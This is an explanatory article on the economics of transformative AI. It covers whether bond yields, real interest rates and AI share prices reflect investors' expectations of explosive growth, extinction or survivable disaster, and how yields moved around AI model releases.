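A 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, raised a different difficulty, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having more of the same goods makes an extra dollar less valuable, but having new goods to buy may not. A person in 1900 with a vast income could buy more carriages, but no antibiotics. People who expect AI to invent things they will badly want therefore have a reason to keep saving. Chow and colleagues had already accepted this point in 2023, citing work by Philip Trammell in which new goods keep marginal utility high however much consumption grows. They also conceded that if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that enriches everyone equally gives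 them no reason to save less.

Even with both concessions, expecting extinction would still raise real interest rates. The economies in the paper's data were also inventing new goods, and their real rates still rose with expected growth. That is a fair answer for ordinary growth, but it doesn't settle whether AI would bring more new goods per point of growth than past technologies did.

### Do people save less when they expect to die?

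There is much less evidence on extinction risk, because nobody has measured how that risk changed over time. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on it and relied mainly on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Americans who are pessimistic about their survival also save less, even after researchers account for income and attitudes to risk.

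These studies support the link between expected death and saving, but not its effect on economy-wide interest rates. They also suggest that AI could lower rates if people expected it to cure diseases, because people who expect to live longer have more reason to save.

Joel Slemrod's research on nuclear war comes closer to a danger that everyone shares. He and his co-authors compared the American saving rate during the Cold War with opinion polls about the likelihood of war and with the Doomsday Clock. Slemrod also compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s, and with Bruce Russett he analysed a 1990 survey of 431 Americans. In the forum post, Chow and colleagues summarise this work as finding that people with a greater fear of nuclear war saved less. The 2023 paper reports the American results with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake, but also reports that saving was lower in countries where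 fear was greater.

These are all correlations. Chow and colleagues also point out that even a full nuclear war might leave many survivors. If people who feared war saved less, they presumably expected either to die or to lose their savings.

Some readers of the post doubted that people who fear doom run down their savings. A person who thinks extinction likely may still plan for survival, since only then will the plans matter. That is a sensible way to choose between plans, but saving still means giving up consumption today for a benefit that comes only if the world survives, so a greater danger should tilt the choice towards spending. The argument also doesn't require households to foresee the danger, because rates can move even if only financial traders foresee it.

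### Real yields since 2023

The American 30-year real yield has risen since the forum post, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% on 31 March 2026, as Halperin noted in an interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center 2026). He said the yield was at its highest in 20 or 25 years but far below the level that 30% growth would imply. In July, bond prices implied higher real rates even as expected inflation fell, according to Axios' *The bond market's new bet on interest rates* (2026).

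If AI alone had caused the 1.15-point increase up to March, the paper's model would imply roughly a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But many other things move these yields. Halperin attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He also thought borrowing by technology companies was probably pushing rates up, citing a bond issue of about $27 billion by Meta. Companies can borrow heavily to build data centres even if nobody expects 30% growth.

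Slower forces also affect interest rates. Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, found that an ageing population, rising inequality, foreign purchases and slower productivity growth had increased demand for American assets since 1950, which tends to lower rates. Growing government debt later increased the supply. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also include compensation for the risk of holding a long-term bond and for the difficulty of selling it quickly. Since the Treasury repays at least the original principal even if consumer prices fall, an investor who expected AI to make everything much cheaper might accept a lower yield on these bonds.

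Christensen and Rudebusch tried to separate some of these causes in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (August 2026). Many estimates of the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate once temporary disturbances have passed, had risen by about a percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in their own market-based estimates over three-day windows around different kinds of news. News about taxes and government spending accounted for about a fifth of the increase and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it, while the estimates fell around releases of AI models. They called the rise a puzzle. If economists can't explain a change of one percentage point, they can't confidently attribute part of it to a moderate probability of transformative AI.

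Federal Reserve officials disagree even about the direction of AI's effect on interest rates. Michael Barr expects the natural rate to rise as companies invest more and households save less. Stephen Miran, a former governor, and Kevin Warsh, the current chair, argue that AI will expand the economy's capacity and hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates.

### Dangers that cancel out

The forum post offers two explanations for low rates: investors don't expect transformative AI, or they are wrong. A third possibility is that investors expect it but fear outcomes that lower rates. Chow and colleagues defined dangerous AI as AI that kills everyone. They acknowledged that lesser disasters are thought to reduce rates, but their main calculation leaves them out.

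If AI brought the disaster risk from Barro's example, a 1% yearly chance of permanently losing half of consumption, it would lower interest rates. With γ = 3, the drop would be enough to offset the increase from an extinction hazard of 6.5% to 7% a year, depending on how one compounds the risks. It could instead offset the increase from a rise in growth of more than two percentage points.

The same thing can happen over the whole life of a bond. If investors see a 20% chance that AI kills everyone within 30 years, that alone would add about 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year yield. But if they also see a 3% chance that AI leaves people with half the consumption they would otherwise have had when the bond matures, and γ is 3, the yield barely changes. This is because the bond, though worthless if everyone dies, is worth eight times as much as usual to people whose consumption has been halved.

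This depends heavily on γ. At γ = 1, the value Chow and colleagues used, losing half of consumption only doubles the value of an extra dollar, so it would take a 20% chance of that loss to offset a 20% chance of extinction. Their choice of γ makes survivable disasters look less important than they do in Barro's work. The offset also requires the loss to last, because a 30-year bond gives little protection against a collapse if the economy recovers before the bond pays out.

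In the forum post, Chow and colleagues tested a downside milder than collapse. With a 20% chance that the economy stops growing by 2053, Cotra's forecast adds 2.1 percentage points to the 30-year rate instead of 3.1, a reduction of about a third. In the 2023 paper, they also noted that greater uncertainty about growth lowers rates, even if average expected growth rises.

The survey evidence on AI risk combines outcomes that can move interest rates in opposite directions. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that the paper cites, the median respondent gave a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". People who lost control of their future but survived in poverty would badly need savings, provided their bonds still paid. An investor who agreed with the 10% estimate could therefore expect rates to rise or fall, depending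 on how the probability divides between death and poverty.

### Who would correct the price?

Chow and colleagues argue that the market can be trusted because investors could make a lot of money by spotting a mistake this large. They estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in yields would cut the value of privately held Treasury debt by about $2 trillion, with about half of that loss on bonds with more than ten years to run. Anyone who foresaw the rise could sell such bonds short and buy them back for less.

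Investors who bet on extinction can profit only if others come to share their fear before the catastrophe, and even then they may have little time to spend the money. A bet on explosive growth can pay in full, but only when people are already much richer and extra money is worth least to them. Investors therefore have less incentive to correct prices than the sums involved suggest, and they have the least incentive when the catastrophe would arrive without warning.

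Chow and colleagues replied that a sudden catastrophe would stop the trade from making money only if AI went from harmless to lethal almost overnight and the market failed to anticipate it. They also described a way to profit that doesn't depend on other investors changing their minds. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. Borrowing $10 is attractive at any interest rate below 100%, since even a $20 repayment costs only $10 on average. That person should borrow now and spend the money, perhaps on AI safety research.

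The logic is sound, but few people can borrow large sums for decades at anything close to the government's rate. Professional traders can take bigger positions, though usually not for so long. One commenter on the post pointed out that many employees of the trading firm Jane Street read about AI risk, and another replied that the firm doesn't make interest-rate bets that could take years to pay off. Others debated whether share prices had reacted too slowly to Covid-19, since the main fall began only on 20 February 2020, weeks after some commenters had started stocking up on supplies. Investors who were right about Covid could still profit within weeks, but someone who sold 30-year bonds short in January 2023 because they feared extinction might have to wait decades, and would lose money in any year when yields fell.

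## Market reactions to new AI models and competing explanations, 2025–2026

One way to isolate AI's effect on interest rates is to look at how yields change when news about AI arrives. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured bond yields in the weeks around major AI model releases and found that they fell. If investors expect transformative AI to bring abundance or extinction, as Chow and colleagues assumed, a release that makes it look closer should instead raise long-term yields.

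### How yields moved around releases

The 2025 study covers 18 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek released on 17 dates in 2023 and 2024. For each date, Andrews and Farboodi compared yields 15 trading days before the release with yields 15 trading days after it. They started the window early because some outside experts use a model before its public release. On average, long-term Treasury yields fell by more than 12 basis points. The decline began about seven trading days before the release and lasted for at least three weeks after it. Yields on corporate and inflation-linked bonds fell too.

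Because standard statistical formulas are unreliable with so few events, Andrews and Farboodi picked as many random trading days as there were model releases, calculated the average yield change around them, and repeated this 5,000 times. For Treasuries of ten years or more, an average change as extreme as the real one would arise by chance only 2% to 3% of the time. With a window of five days on each side, the result was no longer significant. Yield movements around releases were of ordinary size but tended to go in the same direction. Andrews and Farboodi had expected unusually large movements in either direction, since some releases impress and others disappoint.

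In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi dropped DeepSeek and extended the sample to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Sixteen of these are in 2025, so the windows around releases often overlap. They therefore used a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases.

They also added a second test that keeps the release dates fixed but shifts the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Unlike the random-date test, it allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to each other. After a correction for testing many maturities at once, the falls in yields in the 15-day window are significant at the 5% level on the random-date test and at the 10% level on the shift test. With 30 days on each side, they are not significant on either test.

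The results are clearest when the releases are grouped by how the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of the first general AI system changed. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from many people. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases when the predicted date moved closer, and changed little around the other 13, when it moved further away. In the shorter window, larger shifts towards an early date also went with larger falls in yields, with a correlation of about 0.6 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds.

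If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't bad news. Metaculus forecasters also estimate the probability that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Their average forecast rose by 0.5 percentage points around the disappointing releases and by 1.3 points around the others. This only weakly supports the suggestion, because almost all of the movement came in 2022 and 2023, and the forecast has been above 95% since then.

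### Other news and an implausible total

Other events can move yields in the same weeks as model releases. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Removing any single date from the sample makes little difference. Removing two or three can make the result statistically insignificant, but yields still fall around the remaining encouraging releases. At long maturities, the falls remain significant after controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when the comparison dates are Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions instead of random days.

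The size of the combined effect is harder to accept. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculated that the 2025 estimates imply a combined fall of 1.5 percentage points in long-term Treasury yields from releases in 2023 and 2024, when the average yield was about 4.25%. Investors would also have had to be surprised in the same direction repeatedly. If they had learned that releases lower yields, they would have bought bonds before the releases, and yields would not have moved much on release days.

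With γ at 2, the 2026 estimates imply equally large changes in beliefs. They imply that each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year (1.47 points over 30 releases) or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points (2.93 points in total). Extreme outcomes include extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi call these "doom" and "bliss", which can't be distinguished using bond prices.

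The yearly probability of doom or bliss can fall by 2.93 points only if it was at least 2.93% to begin with. A yearly chance of 2.93% amounts to about 60% over 30 years and would have added about three points to the 30-year real yield, which was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. A fall in this probability therefore can't plausibly explain the whole effect.

Andrews and Farboodi have further evidence that a change in the probability of doom or bliss can't by itself explain the bond price movements. Either outcome would make ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. But long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, so something else must have changed, and expected inflation was probably part of it.

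### From pessimism to several explanations

In July 2025, Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors took AI's effects on growth seriously but that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism about the direction of these effects". MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* similarly suggests that investors may doubt AI will bring widespread gains in living standards. Andrews and Farboodi's abstract, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research later that year, lists lower growth and a lower chance of extreme outcomes but doesn't mention pessimism. By July 2026, they presented lower growth as only one possible explanation and said their data couldn't distinguish it from several others.

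They gave little attention to one possible explanation, a greater fear of disasters that people survive. In their calculations, greater uncertainty about growth did not explain the falls. But the 2025 version tests for uncertainty about a permanent growth rate, which affects interest rates more the longer the loan. A disaster that is equally likely every year lowers the rate for every future year by the same amount, so it would appear in the calculation as lower growth.

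This explanation also requires a much smaller change in beliefs. If γ is 3, yields fall by ten basis points when the yearly chance of permanently losing half of consumption rises by one in 7,000. Over 30 releases, that chance would have to rise by about 0.4 percentage points in total to have the same effect as the 2.93-point fall in the chance of doom or bliss. The explanation is at least as consistent with the data as a collapse in expected growth, though this doesn't show that investors had such a disaster in mind.

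### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in the 2025 study were closed, meaning only the company that made them could run or modify them. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, bringing the sample to 23 open and 24 closed. Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points in the 15 trading days before and after a closed release, and rose by 11 to 15 around an open one. When he combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero, which removes the implausible total.

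The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones. In a simpler comparison of median changes, most of the rise was within the range that random dates would produce. Inflation-linked yields moved in the same directions but by less.

Yields moved differently after open and closed releases, which suggests that investors were not reacting only to technical progress. Björkegren found no consistent differences in yield changes by a model's performance, its distance from the best available model or, among open models, whether a Chinese company made it. Investors may care about who will profit from the technology. Open models might also encourage more companies to borrow and invest, which would raise rates. The release dates may have coincided with unrelated news.

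Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date closer and those that moved it away, which appears to contradict the 2026 results. But the samples differ, and if open releases that move the date closer raise yields while closed ones that do so lower them, a mixed sample would show little overall effect. His separate estimates for open and closed releases are consistent with this but very imprecise. Andrews and Farboodi, however, report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, to their sample.

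Borrowing to build data centres is also pushing yields up. The Dallas Fed (2026) cites Wall Street estimates that AI companies with good credit ratings would issue about $300 billion of bonds in 2026. AI borrowing could require investors to absorb about an eighth as much long-term interest-rate risk as Treasury issuance does. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) quotes analysts who partly blamed AI investment when 30-year yields rose in May to their highest level since 2007. Inflation fears and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve also contributed.

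### Does AI make government debt safer?

Treasury bonds are not perfectly safe, and good news about AI might make them safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, note that future budget surpluses ultimately have to pay for government debt. Faster economic growth raises tax revenue but not most spending. They cite official estimates that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect.

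They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. They put the resulting fall in Treasury yields at about 70 basis points in one passage and 101 in another. With an extra 0.5 points of growth, government debt would reach 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. These figures allow for higher growth raising real interest rates. Without that effect, the $1.3 trillion gain would be $2.5 trillion. In this account, the risk-free rate still rises with growth, as Chow and colleagues predicted, but Treasury yields fall because investors demand less compensation for the risk in the government's finances.

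Investors respond to fiscal news. In *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?*, Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig (2025) estimate that a persistent deficit increase of 1% of GDP raises the ten-year yield by 6.75 basis points. Kung, Lustig and Paron report that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over 15 days around AI releases. By the earlier estimate, fiscal news alone could explain that fall only if one release improved the budget balance by about 1.3% of GDP for years, which seems far too much for a new AI model.

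Andrews and Farboodi also found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which should have fallen if investors expected extra tax revenue to make default less likely. Even if revenue did rise, Congress might respond by cutting taxes. Kung, Lustig and Paron note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

### Who owns the gains

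The other explanations drop the assumption that everyone shares in growth. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca models an economy in which AI can do most human work and annual growth rises from 2% to 11%. The risk-free rate falls to near zero, and the equity premium rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain this mechanism as AI moving wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may own few risky assets and may expect their wages to fall.

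Under the basic interest-rate rule, the rate depends heavily on whether bondholders share in economic growth. With time preference at 2% and γ at 2, growth of 11% that everyone shares implies an interest rate of 24%. If bondholders instead expect AI to be a survivable disaster for them, shrinking their own consumption by 1% a year, the rate is zero, however fast the rest of the economy grows.

Andrews and Farboodi also describe a milder version by Ricardo Caballero. In his model, AI makes wealthy households richer, and they save a larger share of what they have. Their saving lowers interest rates even if nobody expects to become poorer.

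A year earlier, Maresca (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about interest rates in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. Maresca assumed that AI will replace all human labour on arrival, and that each household will then control a share of the AI labour in proportion to the capital it owns. Households therefore compete to accumulate capital before AI arrives, but none gets ahead because they are identical and save equally.

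The one-year interest rate is 9.9% with Cotra's forecasts for the arrival of AI and 16.3% with Metaculus forecasts, which give a higher probability of arrival in the next few years. Without the competition, it would be about 3% with either set of forecasts. The 30-year rate is about 12%, compared with 6% to 7% without the competition.

In this model, lenders demand a high interest rate even though households are saving more, which usually lowers rates. Only capital earns a share of AI labour, so anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up that share. The return on capital falls as households accumulate more of it. If bonds also counted towards a household's share, lenders would give up nothing, and the interest rate would fall with the return on capital. Households initially save about 80% of output, which Maresca acknowledges is extreme.

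The two models differ on whether the investors who set the price of safe bonds will share in the gains from AI. In the 2025 model, every household can buy a claim on those gains beforehand and all end up with equal portions, so everyone expects to be richer. In the 2026 model, the gains go largely to other people. Share ownership is very unequal in reality, which favours the 2026 model's assumption, although many bondholders also own shares.

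### AI shares as insurance

People who expect to lose from AI have a reason to buy shares in AI companies. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI halves an investor's consumption next year. If the investor's relative risk aversion (γ) is 3, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to them in that event. Suppose also that each asset being compared pays $100 on average. This example leaves out growth and impatience.

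| Asset | Pays if AI does no harm (99%) | Pays if AI halves consumption (1%) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | $99 | $199 | $114 |
| Safe bond | $100 | $100 | $107 |
| Other share | $101 | $1 | $100 |

The AI share's price is 0.99 × $99 + 0.01 × 8 × $199, or about $114. Its owner loses money on average and accepts the loss as the cost of insurance. An investor whose own consumption was safe would also pay $114 if they thought the chance of the $199 payment was 15% rather than 1%, so the same high price can come from fear or from optimism. If the 1% event were extinction, the payments in that column would be worthless, and the AI share would be the cheapest of the three, at $98.

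*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a full model based on this idea. In its main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI companies more than triple. Households can't buy the privately held AI companies that receive much of the gain, so they bid up the price of the AI shares they can buy.

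With γ at 4 and a 1% yearly chance of this event, AI shares in the model trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If households kept their full share of consumption, both ratios would be about 9. If a fifth of such advances caused extinction instead, the ratio for AI shares would fall to 20.5.

The model also implies that AI shares return about three percentage points a year less than a risk-free bond, on average. An investor who buys them out of optimism would expect a higher return. Past returns can't easily show which explanation is right, because the event the shares insure against hasn't happened. Chen notes that shares on the technology-heavy NASDAQ exchange have risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that some of the difference reflects higher earnings. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement around AI releases in the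 S&P 500 or Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. If releases made investors more eager for this insurance, Nvidia's price should have risen.

AI generated the paper, according to its abstract. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gave AI agents an outline and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. In the preface, Chen warns that a result about households blocking AI development is wrong as stated. The share valuations come from a separate part of the model, and those for a 1% yearly chance follow from its equations.

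The accounts make different predictions about what happens when investors come to expect more from AI, except in the second row, where a release makes them expect less:

| Account | Safe yields | Equity premium | AI share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues: everyone gets richer or everyone dies | Rise | Little change in the basic model | Could rise or fall |
| Andrews and Farboodi, 2025: lower growth, or less chance of doom or bliss | Fall | Little change in the basic model | Could rise or fall |
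| Kung, Lustig and Paron: stronger public finances | Treasury yields fall, though the risk-free rate rises | No prediction | No prediction |
| Maresca, 2026: bondholders miss the gains | Fall to near zero | Rises from 6% to over 20% | Unclear: profits grow faster, but investors demand higher returns |
| Maresca, 2025: households compete for AI labour | Rise to 10–16% for one-year loans | Negative: capital earns less than bonds | No separate AI shares |
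| Chen: AI shares as insurance | Fall by about two points at a 1% yearly risk | Negative for AI shares | Rise, but less if extinction is likely |
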